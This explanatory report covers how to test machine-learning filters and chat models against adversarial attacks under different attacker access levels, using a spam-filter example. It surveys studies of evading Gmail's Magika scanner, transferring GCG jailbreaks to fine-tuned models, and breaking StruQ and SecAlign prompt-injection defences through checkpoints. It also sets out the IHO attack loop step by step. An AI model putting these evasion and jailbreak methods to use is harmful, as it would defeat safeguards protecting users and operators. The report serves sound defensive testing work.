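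The researchers had to do more than fool Magika to get malware through the whole system. Gmail seemed to send any file ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, so they removed the extension. They also chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise, and altered it to mislead older file-type detectors as well. Gmail delivered the result to a second account they controlled. A recipient would still have to open a file with no extension, which works only on some operating systems.

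The researchers and Gmail's developers then looked for ways to make the private model differ from the public one. They assumed an attacker who knows the architecture and training method and can collect similar data, but doesn't have the private parameters or any secret key. Such an attacker has to train substitute models and rely on transfer.

| Change to the private model | Result | How a stronger attacker responded |
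|---|---|---|
| Retraining from a new random start | 35% success with 10 changed bytes, compared with about 90% using the model's own weights | Trained more substitutes, which brought success close to that of a direct attack |
| Different architecture | Lower success | Trained substitutes with varied architectures |
| Secret choice of which bytes to read | Much lower success from a single substitute | Trained up to 4,096 variants, which raised success above 90% |
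| Adversarial training | Resisted small changes, but accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when training covered 10-byte changes | Changed more bytes than the training had covered |
| One round of encryption with a secret key | 20% success with 50 changed bytes | Had already trained 512 substitutes with other keys |

The first row shows that a transfer test can understate risk. A tester who trained only one substitute would have concluded that retraining had removed most of the risk, but an attacker with more computation and no additional access to Gmail could restore nearly all of it.

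The encryption defence splits the bytes into blocks of 16 and partly scrambles each block before the model reads it. A change to one byte then affects others in a way that is hard to predict without the key, so the key, like the model, must be protected from theft. Full encryption would make the file unreadable to the model too, so Gmail uses only one round of the cipher, which adds less than a microsecond per file. Nasr and colleagues accept that someone with full access, or with a large budget for querying the live system, could still succeed.

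The spam-filter company probably can't copy this defence, because its base model learned from ordinary text and would handle scrambled tokens poorly. Nasr's group also say it is unclear whether the method would work on harder tasks.

### Fine-tuned descendants of a public model

The substitute models in the Magika study were trained from scratch. A spammer who knows which base model the company used can start from the same parameters. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps with jailbreaks. They fine-tuned each of eight public chat models on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. The attacker had the base model's parameters but could not query the fine-tuned version.

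The table gives success rates on 100 harmful requests, averaged over the five fine-tuned versions of each base model. AutoDAN evolves prompts using the model's loss, and the last column shows a new attack designed to transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned versions. A prompt counted as a successful transfer only if it worked on both the base model and the fine-tuned version.

| Base model | GCG, target's weights | GCG, base only | AutoDAN, target's weights | AutoDAN, base only | New attack, base only |
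|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 15.8% | 6.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 47.0% | 19.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 100.0% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 82.0% | 52.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 89.4% | 60.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 53.6% | 28.2% | 67.2% |
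| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 87.4% | 50.4% | 85.6% |

Without the target's weights, GCG kept 32% to 56% of its success. The new attack did much better, and for four of the eight base models it beat both older attacks run with the target's weights. A company that tested its own fine-tuned model with GCG alone could report far fewer failures than an outsider with the base model could cause. Someone with the target's weights could also run the new attack.

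A fixed role-play prompt worked on at most 9% of requests, so the fine-tuned models still refused most of the time, and a loss of safety training alone doesn't explain these successes. Knowing the right base model also helped, since for six of the eight models, GCG prompts built on it did better than a version of GCG that used other public models. The suffixes that Ehghaghi and colleagues moved from a small model to a larger one worked on only 15% of requests.

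The percentages don't apply directly to the spam filter. A fine-tuned chat model inherits its refusals from the base model, so an attack on the base model already targets the right behaviour. The filter learned to recognise spam during fine-tuning, and the public base model has no spam label to attack. A spammer would first have to fine-tune a copy on other spam data. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that attacks also transfer from base models to fine-tuned classifiers, so this could work, but their own results don't show how often.

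### A closed model behind an interface

Now suppose the company had built the filter on a model that no outsider can download. A spammer with a customer account would see only the confidence score. A score-only test with a realistic number of queries would then fairly estimate what that spammer can find today. If the interface returned only a label, the same test would probably overestimate what the spammer could do.

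The estimate could still be too low if the spammer was more patient than the tester, or prepared emails on unrelated public models. The second method is unreliable. In the jailbreak study, the version of GCG that used other public models succeeded on 0.6% to 21.8% of requests for seven of the base models, and on 40.2% for Llama-2-7B. A provider can't rule out a success rate that high in advance, and the attacker can prepare the attack without querying the provider.

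### Insiders, thieves and the option of retraining

An employee who copies the filter, or a thief who breaks in, can run every test the company can. They may also know about defences that an outsider would have to discover, such as a perplexity filter or a secret key. The company should therefore assume full access when it estimates the harm from a theft, and estimate the chance of a theft separately.

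Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it does what they want, as Jain and colleagues pointed out for chat models, so they may not need to search for a strange string of tokens. Whether testing inputs is still useful in this case depends on whose computer runs the model when the harm occurs.

An attacker who wants instructions that a released chat model refuses to write can run the model themselves. A short fine-tuning run may remove the refusals for every request, so the attacker doesn't need to manipulate the input. Gradient tests and score-only tests can both miss this route to misuse, which is the easiest one, so the developer has to test how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

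A spammer, by contrast, has to get past a filter that the company runs, and retraining a stolen copy doesn't change that filter. The same is true for someone sending malware to Gmail or aiming prompt injections at someone else's assistant. In these cases, the stolen copy is useful only for practicing attacks.

An insider who could also change files on the company's server would need neither method, because they could replace the filter or add their own address to a list of trusted senders. Robustness tests don't measure that risk, so the company would have to limit it with ordinary access controls.

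### The case for testing with more access than attackers have

One reason to test with full access, even for a company that expects attackers to see only confidence scores, is to leave a safety margin. Engineers design a bridge to hold several times the load they expect, and cryptographers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, applied the idea to classifiers that detect intrusions in network traffic. They consider it highly unrealistic that an outsider would have gradients for such an internal system, but they tested with gradients anyway, reasoning that a design that survives harsh conditions should do at least as well in milder ones.

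That reasoning holds only if a gradient-based test is harsher than a score-only one. elShehaby and Matrawy described gradient attacks as a theoretical worst case, and used three of them but no score-only search. If a model's gradients are masked, passing such a test gives no real margin of safety against score-only attacks.

Another reason is that attacks improve after a model is deployed. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about defences that train a language model to resist prompt injection. Its first version, *Alignment Under Pressure*, argued for testing against "informed adversaries" who know more than a real attacker would. Developers usually test a defence against the best attacks available at the time, and when a better one appears, a fix can be slow to develop and hard to distribute. If other companies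 have already fine-tuned the model, the fix may never reach all of them.

The informed adversary in this study has the checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during fine-tuning. Early checkpoints are still easy to fool, and each one differs only slightly from the next. The attack takes advantage of this as follows:

1. Run GCG on an early checkpoint until it finds a suffix that makes the model obey the hidden instruction.
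2. Use that suffix as the starting point for an attack on the next checkpoint.
3. Continue through the checkpoints to the finished model.

Yang and colleagues tested two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on three open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The hidden instruction told the model to print "Hacked", and each success rate came from 50 prompts. GCG, run for 500 steps from the usual row of exclamation marks, succeeded on 6% of prompts against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SecAlign. With checkpoints, the highest success rates on any model were 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. Giving ordinary GCG the same total number of steps barely helped, so the gain came from better starting points. Checkpoints also raised the success rate of BEAST, a different search algorithm, from 0% to 80%.

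The comparison is between ordinary full access and something stronger, so it isn't direct evidence about score-only tests. But it shows that a developer can have the weights, run a standard gradient attack and still miss nearly all the failures that could be found.

The group also searched for a single suffix that would work on many prompts. They developed it on ten prompts and tried it on 198 others, where it succeeded 75.3% of the time against Llama with SecAlign. Ordinary GCG produced a suffix that never worked. If an attacker can use the suffix on $k$ different prompts and each succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success is

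$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

With $s = 0.753$ and five prompts, this is 99.9%. The formula assumes independent attempts, so its result will be too high if some users always write prompts that resist the suffix.

Real attackers rarely have a developer's checkpoints, and Yang's group tested two ways of doing without them. The first applies when the attacker has both the original and the defended model. They can blend the two sets of parameters,

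$$\theta_t = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + t\,\theta_{\text{defended}},$$

and raise $t$ from 0 to 1 in small steps to create artificial checkpoints. With 51 such models, the attack succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts. The sample is small, and its 95% interval runs from 70% to 97%. This route is open to anyone when a developer releases a defended model, or to a thief who steals one built on a public model. It also weakens the retraining objection, since here an attacker alters copies of a model in order to find inputs that fool the original.

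The second method doesn't need the target's weights. The researchers found a suffix on their own defended copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then used it on Meta-SecAlign-8B without further searching. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a separately released model built on Llama-3.1 with a newer version of the same defence. The suffix worked 63.9% of the time. Suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen models never worked, so this is evidence about close relatives of the target, not closed models in general. Making a model print one word is also easier than most of what a criminal would want.

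Later events support the argument about future attacks. Other researchers have since broken these defences with methods that need no checkpoints, including the reinforcement learning and search attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A developer who tested with checkpoints before release could have learned that the defences were weak without inventing those attacks.

Extra access can also reduce the computation needed to find failures. Fine-tuning produces the checkpoints anyway, and Yang and colleagues estimate that their audit takes about as much computation as a standard evaluation. The spam-filter company could try something similar after adversarial training, using emails that fooled the filter before training as starting points for attacks on each later version.

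Stephen Casper, lead author of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argues for a broader kind of test, which Casper calls generalised adversarial testing. The tester may change the model's internal activations or fine-tune it on a few examples, as well as changing its input. For a model whose weights are public or might leak, this tests something an attacker could do. Casper notes that Meta tested Llama 2 mainly from the outside, even though it planned to release the weights.

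Casper also recommends these tests for high-stakes models that the public can reach only through an interface, because no search over inputs can find every failure. Casper hypothesises that if a harmful behaviour is hard to produce even by manipulating the model's internals, it will be rarer still among ordinary inputs, but says this needs testing.

The comparison with bridges is weaker for tests that change a model's activations. An engineer measures both the expected load and the breaking load in tonnes, so the margin is clear, but nobody knows how large a change to the activations corresponds to replacing ten words in an email. A company could spend money fixing failures that occur only in internal states no email would produce. A pass would be reassuring, but a failure would be hard to interpret unless the tester could find a real input that produced it.

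### The case for assuming less access

The main opposing argument is that attackers have easier options. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found no evidence in the AI Incident Database of a real incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning phishing detector was uncertain about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

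Facebook's spam detection system, another of their cases, has several layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn from repeated queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may not be able to tell which part caught the message. A test that returns instant, exact scores from one model would give the attacker far more feedback than Facebook's system does.

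Attackers can also use skill in place of computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector that entrants could only query, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so query counts were a poor guide to how long the work took. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include human effort, which none of the 88 papers they reviewed had measured. They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

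This is good evidence that gradient attacks were not a common problem in 2022, but weaker evidence that nobody used them. An incident database contains only the attacks that someone noticed and reported. The phishing sample came from pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any page that fooled the detector completely. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Gradient attacks may also take less human effort now, since the AI agents in *Claudini* wrote and tuned new ones themselves.

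Nasr and colleagues agree that gradient attacks on production systems have been very rare, and that the usual explanation is that attackers have easier methods. They present Gmail as an exception, because disguising malware from a specialised scanner is laborious and changing a few bytes to avoid that scanner could be easier.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the argument about cost into a formula. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and they ask how much loss is worth accepting. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $r$ the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on anything else. Leaving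 out the cost of training, solving their equation gives a break-even loss of

$$z = \frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}.$$

If the model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the limit rises to 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models, except where attacks are frequent or especially costly.

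Spam filters face attacks constantly, so the company may well be one of the exceptions. The argument is also about whether to pay for a defence, and a test costs much less. The formula assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and a robustness test can replace that assumption with a measured success rate.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Some had experienced attacks on their models' inputs or training data, but respondents seemed more worried about ordinary security threats. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners about what third parties could access. The model was public for 7.7% and inaccessible to third parties for 75.5%. In 4.1% of cases, a third party had both the model and a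 way to submit inputs, which a full-access attack needs. Third parties could submit inputs, with or without access to the model, in 34.6% of cases.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to attackers, including about how many queries they can send. The next table compares the practitioners' answers with the queries needed in 11 published attacks that work without the weights:

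| Queries open to third parties | Share of practitioners | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | Not applicable |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |
| No answer | 19.1% | Not applicable |

Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few of the practitioners' systems had a limit in that range. These figures make many score-only attacks, as well as gradient attacks, less realistic for these systems. TextFooler averaged 357 queries on short news articles, and the search for suffixes against Jev allowed 2,000 for each text. Only about 24% of the practitioners said that a third party could send 1,000 queries or more. Grosse and colleagues add that a company with no limit could easily introduce one, and that a security assessment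 should not rely on a setting that is so easy to change.

The real threat may be greater than the survey suggests, because practitioners reported only the access they knew about. The questions also counted clients as internal users, so the third-party figures may leave out a spammer with a customer account. Grosse's group had planned to ask whether systems hid their confidence scores, but dropped the question after trial runs because it was too specific for such a varied sample. The 34.6% therefore can't be divided into score-only and output-only access.

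A secret model may also have been fine-tuned from a public one. In the same survey, 48.1% of practitioners said they fine-tuned models from third parties. That share and the 75.5% whose models were inaccessible add up to 123.6%, so at least 23.6% must be in both groups. The survey doesn't report how many of the original models were public, but where they were, an attacker could develop attacks on them without querying the secret model. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer because some systems accept inputs but return nothing.

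The evidence about real attackers therefore doesn't support treating score-only access as the realistic default. If the company limits each customer to 100 queries, a spammer who relies on confidence scores can't use most of the methods described earlier, but one who practises on a copy of the public base model may need only a few queries to check which emails get through.

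## How to design and report a test under more than one access assumption

The company can attack its spam filter using gradients, confidence scores or emails prepared on another model, and each attack will have its own success rate. These rates are comparable only if the attacks follow the same rules, so the company should set those rules first.

### From the threat model to the choice of attacks

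The tester should first set the same permitted changes for both attacks. If the score-only attack on a spam filter may replace ten words while the gradient attack may also append twenty unusual tokens, the gradient attack could do better just because it has more freedom. Both should replace at most ten words and keep the offer and link in place. An attack succeeds if the complete filter, given the raw text, labels the altered spam as legitimate and a person confirms that the offer and link have survived.

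The company also has to decide which messages to count. Yang and colleagues counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) counts every unsafe reply to an attacked request, even if the system also answered the same request unsafely without the attack. Suppose the filter misses 20 of 120 spam messages before any attack, and an attack gets 45 of the other 100 through. Under Yang's definition, the success rate is 45%. If the 20 missed messages still get through, the rate under the benchmark's definition is 65 of 120, or 54%.

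A report should state the attacker's access and the tester's access separately. For the filter, the company might write that the expected attacker has a customer account, sees a score rounded to two decimals, can send 500 queries per message and may know the base model. The tester has the parameters, the gradients and unrounded scores. If the company ran a score-only search on its own copy using scores with six decimals, it would overestimate what the customer can do, so a test meant to represent that customer has to round the scores to two decimals.

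The attacks should then cover each route in the threat model. This filter needs a gradient attack limited to the permitted word swaps, a score-only search, and a transfer attack prepared on several fine-tuned copies of the public base model. If the gradient attack fails, the tester should check for gradient masking before treating the failure as evidence of robustness.

### Two ways to match budgets

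*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends fixing either the budget or the success rate when comparing attacks. Researchers often report only one setting, usually the one with the highest success rate, which can make an attack seem to need more compute than it does. With its default settings, GCG runs 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request, but Beyer's group found that it had already succeeded on many requests after far fewer steps.

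A score-only search against the spam filter could try about 257,500 versions of one email with the same computation as GCG at its default settings. Comparing the attacks at that budget would show how much the gradients help, but no customer could send that many queries. To estimate the risk from a customer, the company has to cap the search at the customer's query limit, even though the two attacks then use different amounts of computation.

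### An invented example with two attacks

The numbers in this example are invented. The company takes 100 spam messages that the filter classifies correctly and runs two attacks on each. The score-only attack may send up to 2,000 queries per message. It gets 20 messages through, the gradient attack gets 35 through, and 10 messages fall to both attacks:

| | Gradient attack succeeds | Gradient attack fails | Total |
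|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only attack succeeds | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Score-only attack fails | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

To combine the results, the company takes the worst outcome for each message. Let $s_{ia}$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on message $i$ and 0 if it fails. The combined success rate is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a s_{ia} = \frac{20 + 35 - 10}{100} = 45\%.$$

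So at most 55% of these messages are safe from every permitted change. The score-only test alone would have put this limit at 80%, and the gradient test alone at 65%. Averaging the two attack success rates would give 27.5%, which is not the success rate of either attack and doesn't show how many messages are vulnerable.

| Question | Answer from the example |
|---|---|
| How often can a customer with 2,000 queries per message succeed using scores alone? | At least 20% of the time |
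| How well does this gradient attack work? | It succeeds on 35% of messages |
| How often could someone with a stolen copy succeed? | At least 45% of the time, because they can run both attacks |
| How many known weak messages did the score-only test miss? | 25 of 45 |
| How many did the gradient test miss? | 10 of 45 |

The 35% is useful for judging the attack, but it doesn't estimate the risk from any realistic attacker. A transfer attack would have its own success rate, and any message that only it got through would raise the combined figure above 45%.

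The company should also keep the result for each message, because the combined rate can't be worked out from the rates of 20% and 35% alone. It would be 35% if the gradient attack succeeded on every message where the score-only attack did, and 55% if the two attacks never succeeded on the same message.

A query limit changes the score-only figure. Suppose the company recorded how many queries each success took:

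| Queries allowed per message | Messages the score-only attack gets through |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 |
| 500 | 11 |
| 2,000 | 20 |

With a limit of 500, the customer's measured success rate falls from 20% to 11%. The combined figure stays at 45%, because the limit doesn't change the filter and doesn't apply to someone who has a copy. If the company reported only the 11%, the limit would look like an improvement in the model.

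Using one long run to estimate an attacker's success at lower query limits can also give too low a figure. Square Attack, for example, shrinks its changes on a schedule that depends on the query limit, and a spammer with 100 queries would plan differently from one with 2,000. The company should rerun the attack at the limit it plans to enforce. It should also state whether the limit applies to each message or to each account, because a spammer can open more accounts.

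### Uncertainty from small samples

One hundred messages are a small sample. If they are a random draw from the company's spam, the 95% interval for the combined rate runs from about 35% to 55%. The gradient attack's interval is 26% to 45%, and the score-only attack's is 13% to 29%. With 400 messages, the combined interval would run from about 40% to 50%.

The separate intervals for the two attacks overlap slightly, but the company ran both attacks on the same messages, so it can get better evidence by comparing the results message by message. This comparison depends on the 35 messages on which only one attack succeeded. The gradient attack succeeded on 25 of them and the score-only attack on 10. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The gradient attack's success rate is an estimated 15 percentage points higher, with an interval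 of roughly 4 to 26.

These intervals reflect only the random choice of messages. A better attack could push the share of messages that fail above 55%, the top of the combined interval. The intervals also leave out randomness in the search, which made Chen's gradient runs differ so widely. The company can repeat each attack with different random seeds, report the average to show what a single run achieves, and include the successes from every run in the combined figure.

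Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give an interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the success rate. Many jailbreak studies use fewer requests than that, sometimes 40 or 50, and don't explain how they selected them. Beyer's group also make a fair case for small datasets, which make research faster and cheaper and are enough when an effect is large. Fifty requests were enough to show that Chen's deterministic defences failed against an attacker who knew about them, but would be too few to distinguish two attacks whose success rates differ by a few percentage points.

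### Uncertainty from the set-up

Software details can affect the result as much as the sample does. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several reasonable configurations. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with Meta's chat template, 16-bit weights and a strict filter on permitted tokens. Switching to the template in Hugging Face's software library raised the success rate to 85%, while using 8-bit weights lowered it to 71%. Removing the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, lowered it to 47%.

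They describe the 8-bit result as a 14-point drop, but that compares it with a run that used a different template, Hugging Face's. When both runs use the same template, the drop is 6 points. Yang and colleagues had found that precision had almost no effect on two smaller text classifiers, so the company can't assume that compression is either harmless or harmful. It should test the version it serves and publish the precision, tokenisation and input template with the result.

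### Uncertainty from automated judges

The spam filter returns a label, so a program can count the failures, and people only need to check whether each altered email is still spam. Tests of chat models are harder to score because they usually rely on a judge model to decide whether each reply is harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with people. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and collected 6,642 replies that one judge had marked as harmful. People agreed on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a balanced sample of these replies, four other judges averaged only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy on all replies would probably be higher, since the sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had recognised. But testers count the replies in the sample as successful attacks, so errors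 on them directly inflate the success rate.

The problem grows with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, an attack that collects $N$ harmless replies to a request has a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

of appearing to succeed at least once. For one reply this is 1%, and for 512 replies it is 99.4%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack called Best-of-N, which makes many small random changes to a request, had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed.

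A finer correction uses the number of flagged replies for each request. If a fraction $p$ of flagged replies are truly harmful, the probability that a request with $K$ flagged replies has at least one real success is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.22$, that is 22% for one flagged reply and 92% for ten. This also assumes independent errors, which is doubtful because a judge may misread every reply to the same request in the same way.

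Beyer and colleagues also found that two popular judges disagreed by up to 25% on the success of particular attacks. They recommend reporting results from at least two judges and checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defence. These checks matter more when several attacks are combined and the worst result per input is taken, because one attack wrongly judged successful is enough to count the input as a failure.

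### The case for simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues argue that much of this noise comes from measuring too many things at once. A typical jailbreak test combines a disputed definition of harm, an attack that aims at a stand-in for harm, and a judge that may be wrong. They propose that some studies use narrow tasks that a program can check, such as getting a model to use a slur. Another proposal is to train a model to hide a key unless it receives a secret input. The tester knows that some input works, so a failed search shows a weakness in the attack. Zimmermann's planted failures serve the same purpose for image classifiers.

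They acknowledge that simple tasks can miss real threats. For example, people discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense could get it past many chat models, which automatic attacks had missed. A test of one model on one narrow task also leaves out the input filters, output filters and user monitoring that real systems have.

In February 2025 they thought that outsiders, who had repeatedly broken published defences for image classifiers, were unlikely to keep doing so for language models because the tests took so much computation and effort. Eight months later, however, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language model defences. Their study used a great deal of computation and more than 500 human attackers, which supports the underlying worry that few groups have the resources for such tests.

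An attack on a spam filter is easy to score because the filter's label is either right or wrong, and the offer and the link are either in the message or missing. A company testing its filter can therefore measure differences between levels of access more reliably than most researchers who study jailbreaks.

### What four recent tools and benchmarks assume

No current benchmark carries out the whole procedure. The MLCommons benchmark (October 2026) measures how systems respond to known jailbreaks. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) is a toolbox for running attacks on open-weight models. *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) proposes Indirect Harm Optimization (IHO) as a standard attack for chat models. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by their gradients without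 attacking them, a method called structural gradient alignment.

| Tool or benchmark | Attacker's assumed access | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v1.0 | One prompt, output only | Access to the system's replies | Change in the rate of unsafe replies |
| AdversariaLLM | Varies by attack, up to full access | Parameters | Success rate and cost of each attack |
| IHO | Many prompts, output only | Replies, a judge and a model to train | Success rate |
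| Structural gradient alignment | None specified | Gradients | Ranking of similar models |

**MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0.** Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight systems, first as written and then in disguised forms. They excluded one of the 12 attacks they implemented because the automated judge couldn't handle it. The unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and they call this 7.57-point difference the resilience gap. Role-play and template attacks had the highest success rate, at 35.7%.

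Three of the systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it, and the benchmark can't show whether they recognised the attacks or failed to understand the requests. The figures for individual hazards also rest on few observations. With 24 requests per hazard and eight systems, the 1.56% baseline for violent crime is three unsafe replies out of 192.

The judge's errors are harder to correct for. On 859 replies that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of replies, yet this judge flagged only 18.65% in the main test under attack. The error rates from the labelled set therefore can't apply to the benchmark as a whole and can't be used to correct its results.

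The assumed attacker sends one prepared prompt and doesn't adapt it to the system. That fits a casual chatbot user, but all eight systems have public weights, so a determined attacker could use gradients or fine-tune the models. The headline figure is also an average over attacks rather than the worst result for each request, so it would correspond to the 27.5% in the invented spam example, not the 45%.

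The AdversariaLLM toolbox comes closest to supporting a test at several levels of access. Its 12 attacks include GCG, attacks that need only the model's replies, and attacks that alter embeddings directly. It records queries, running time and FLOPs for each attack, and separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample replies to it. A tester can use these records to match budgets in whichever way the question requires.

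It also checks that ordinary text can produce every token sequence an attack finds. Older software checked the added tokens separately and missed cases where they merged with neighbouring text. In 3,000 GCG runs, the new check rejected 2% more candidates than the older software, and 94% of the runs contained at least one of these extra candidates. The check and other corrections to tokenisation together raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on one Llama-2 model.

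*AdversariaLLM* mainly supports open-weight models with defences built into the parameters. It doesn't directly support a separate defence such as SmoothLLM, so a company with a spelling corrector in front of its filter would have to add the corrector to the test. The tester also has to keep embedding attacks out of the combined figure, because they create inputs that couldn't come from any email.

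**Indirect Harm Optimization.** IHO trains an attacking model from the target's replies:

1. A language model that fills in blanks writes 32-token prompts for each harmful request.
2. The target answers them, and a judge scores the answers for harm.
3. The method pairs prompts that led to high scores with prompts that led to low ones, and trains the attacking model to prefer the high-scoring kind.
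4. The improved model writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

The revised version of the paper, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, compares IHO with GCG and other attacks on 60 requests. Each attack in the table could draw 512 replies per request from the target:

| Target | GCG | Best other attack without gradients | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
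| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 73% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 32% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 10% | 22% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B with continuous adversarial training | 2% | 42% | 57% |

A developer who tested Circuit Breakers with GCG alone would have found no failures. This is a strong reason to include an attack like IHO even when gradients are available, but it is weaker evidence about the value of gradients, because the attacks also differed in their aims. GCG is designed to make the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, while IHO learns from the judged harm of the whole reply. The researchers gave both attacks the same number of replies but did not match their computation.

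IHO also learns from a judge that can be wrong. One of the researchers labelled a sample of replies without knowing which attack had produced them, and found that the automatic scores overstated success by up to 213%. The correction was especially large for Circuit Breakers, though IHO still did better than the strongest competing attack. Prompts also transferred poorly between models that differed a lot in robustness. For the spam filter, the company could replace the judge with the filter's own label, and a model that fills in blanks might suit a rule that allows ten replaced words, but nobody seems to have tried this.

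**Structural gradient alignment.** This method applies to image inputs. It computes one gradient per picture and turns both the picture and the gradient into maps of their edges. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of edge pixels in the two maps, one of its measures of overlap is

$$\frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

If two maps had 100 edge pixels each and shared 40, they would score 0.4. The idea is that robust models tend to be sensitive to object outlines, while fragile models are sensitive to scattered pixels.

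Wang and colleagues tested 38 models with ten unlabelled pictures at a time. Their method agreed with an attack-based test about which of two models was more robust 83.72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was above 95% for one group of image classifiers, but between 70% and 76% for five models that answer questions about pictures. Their method ranked 14 classifiers in about 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one classifier.

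The method is fast, so it is useful for choosing which models to attack first, and the researchers recommend it for that. A score doesn't identify any input that fails, and it doesn't give an upper or lower bound on worst-case robustness. Scores can rank models only when the models face the same task and the same limit on input changes. Djilani's results with Square Attack suggest that even ranking may not require gradients.
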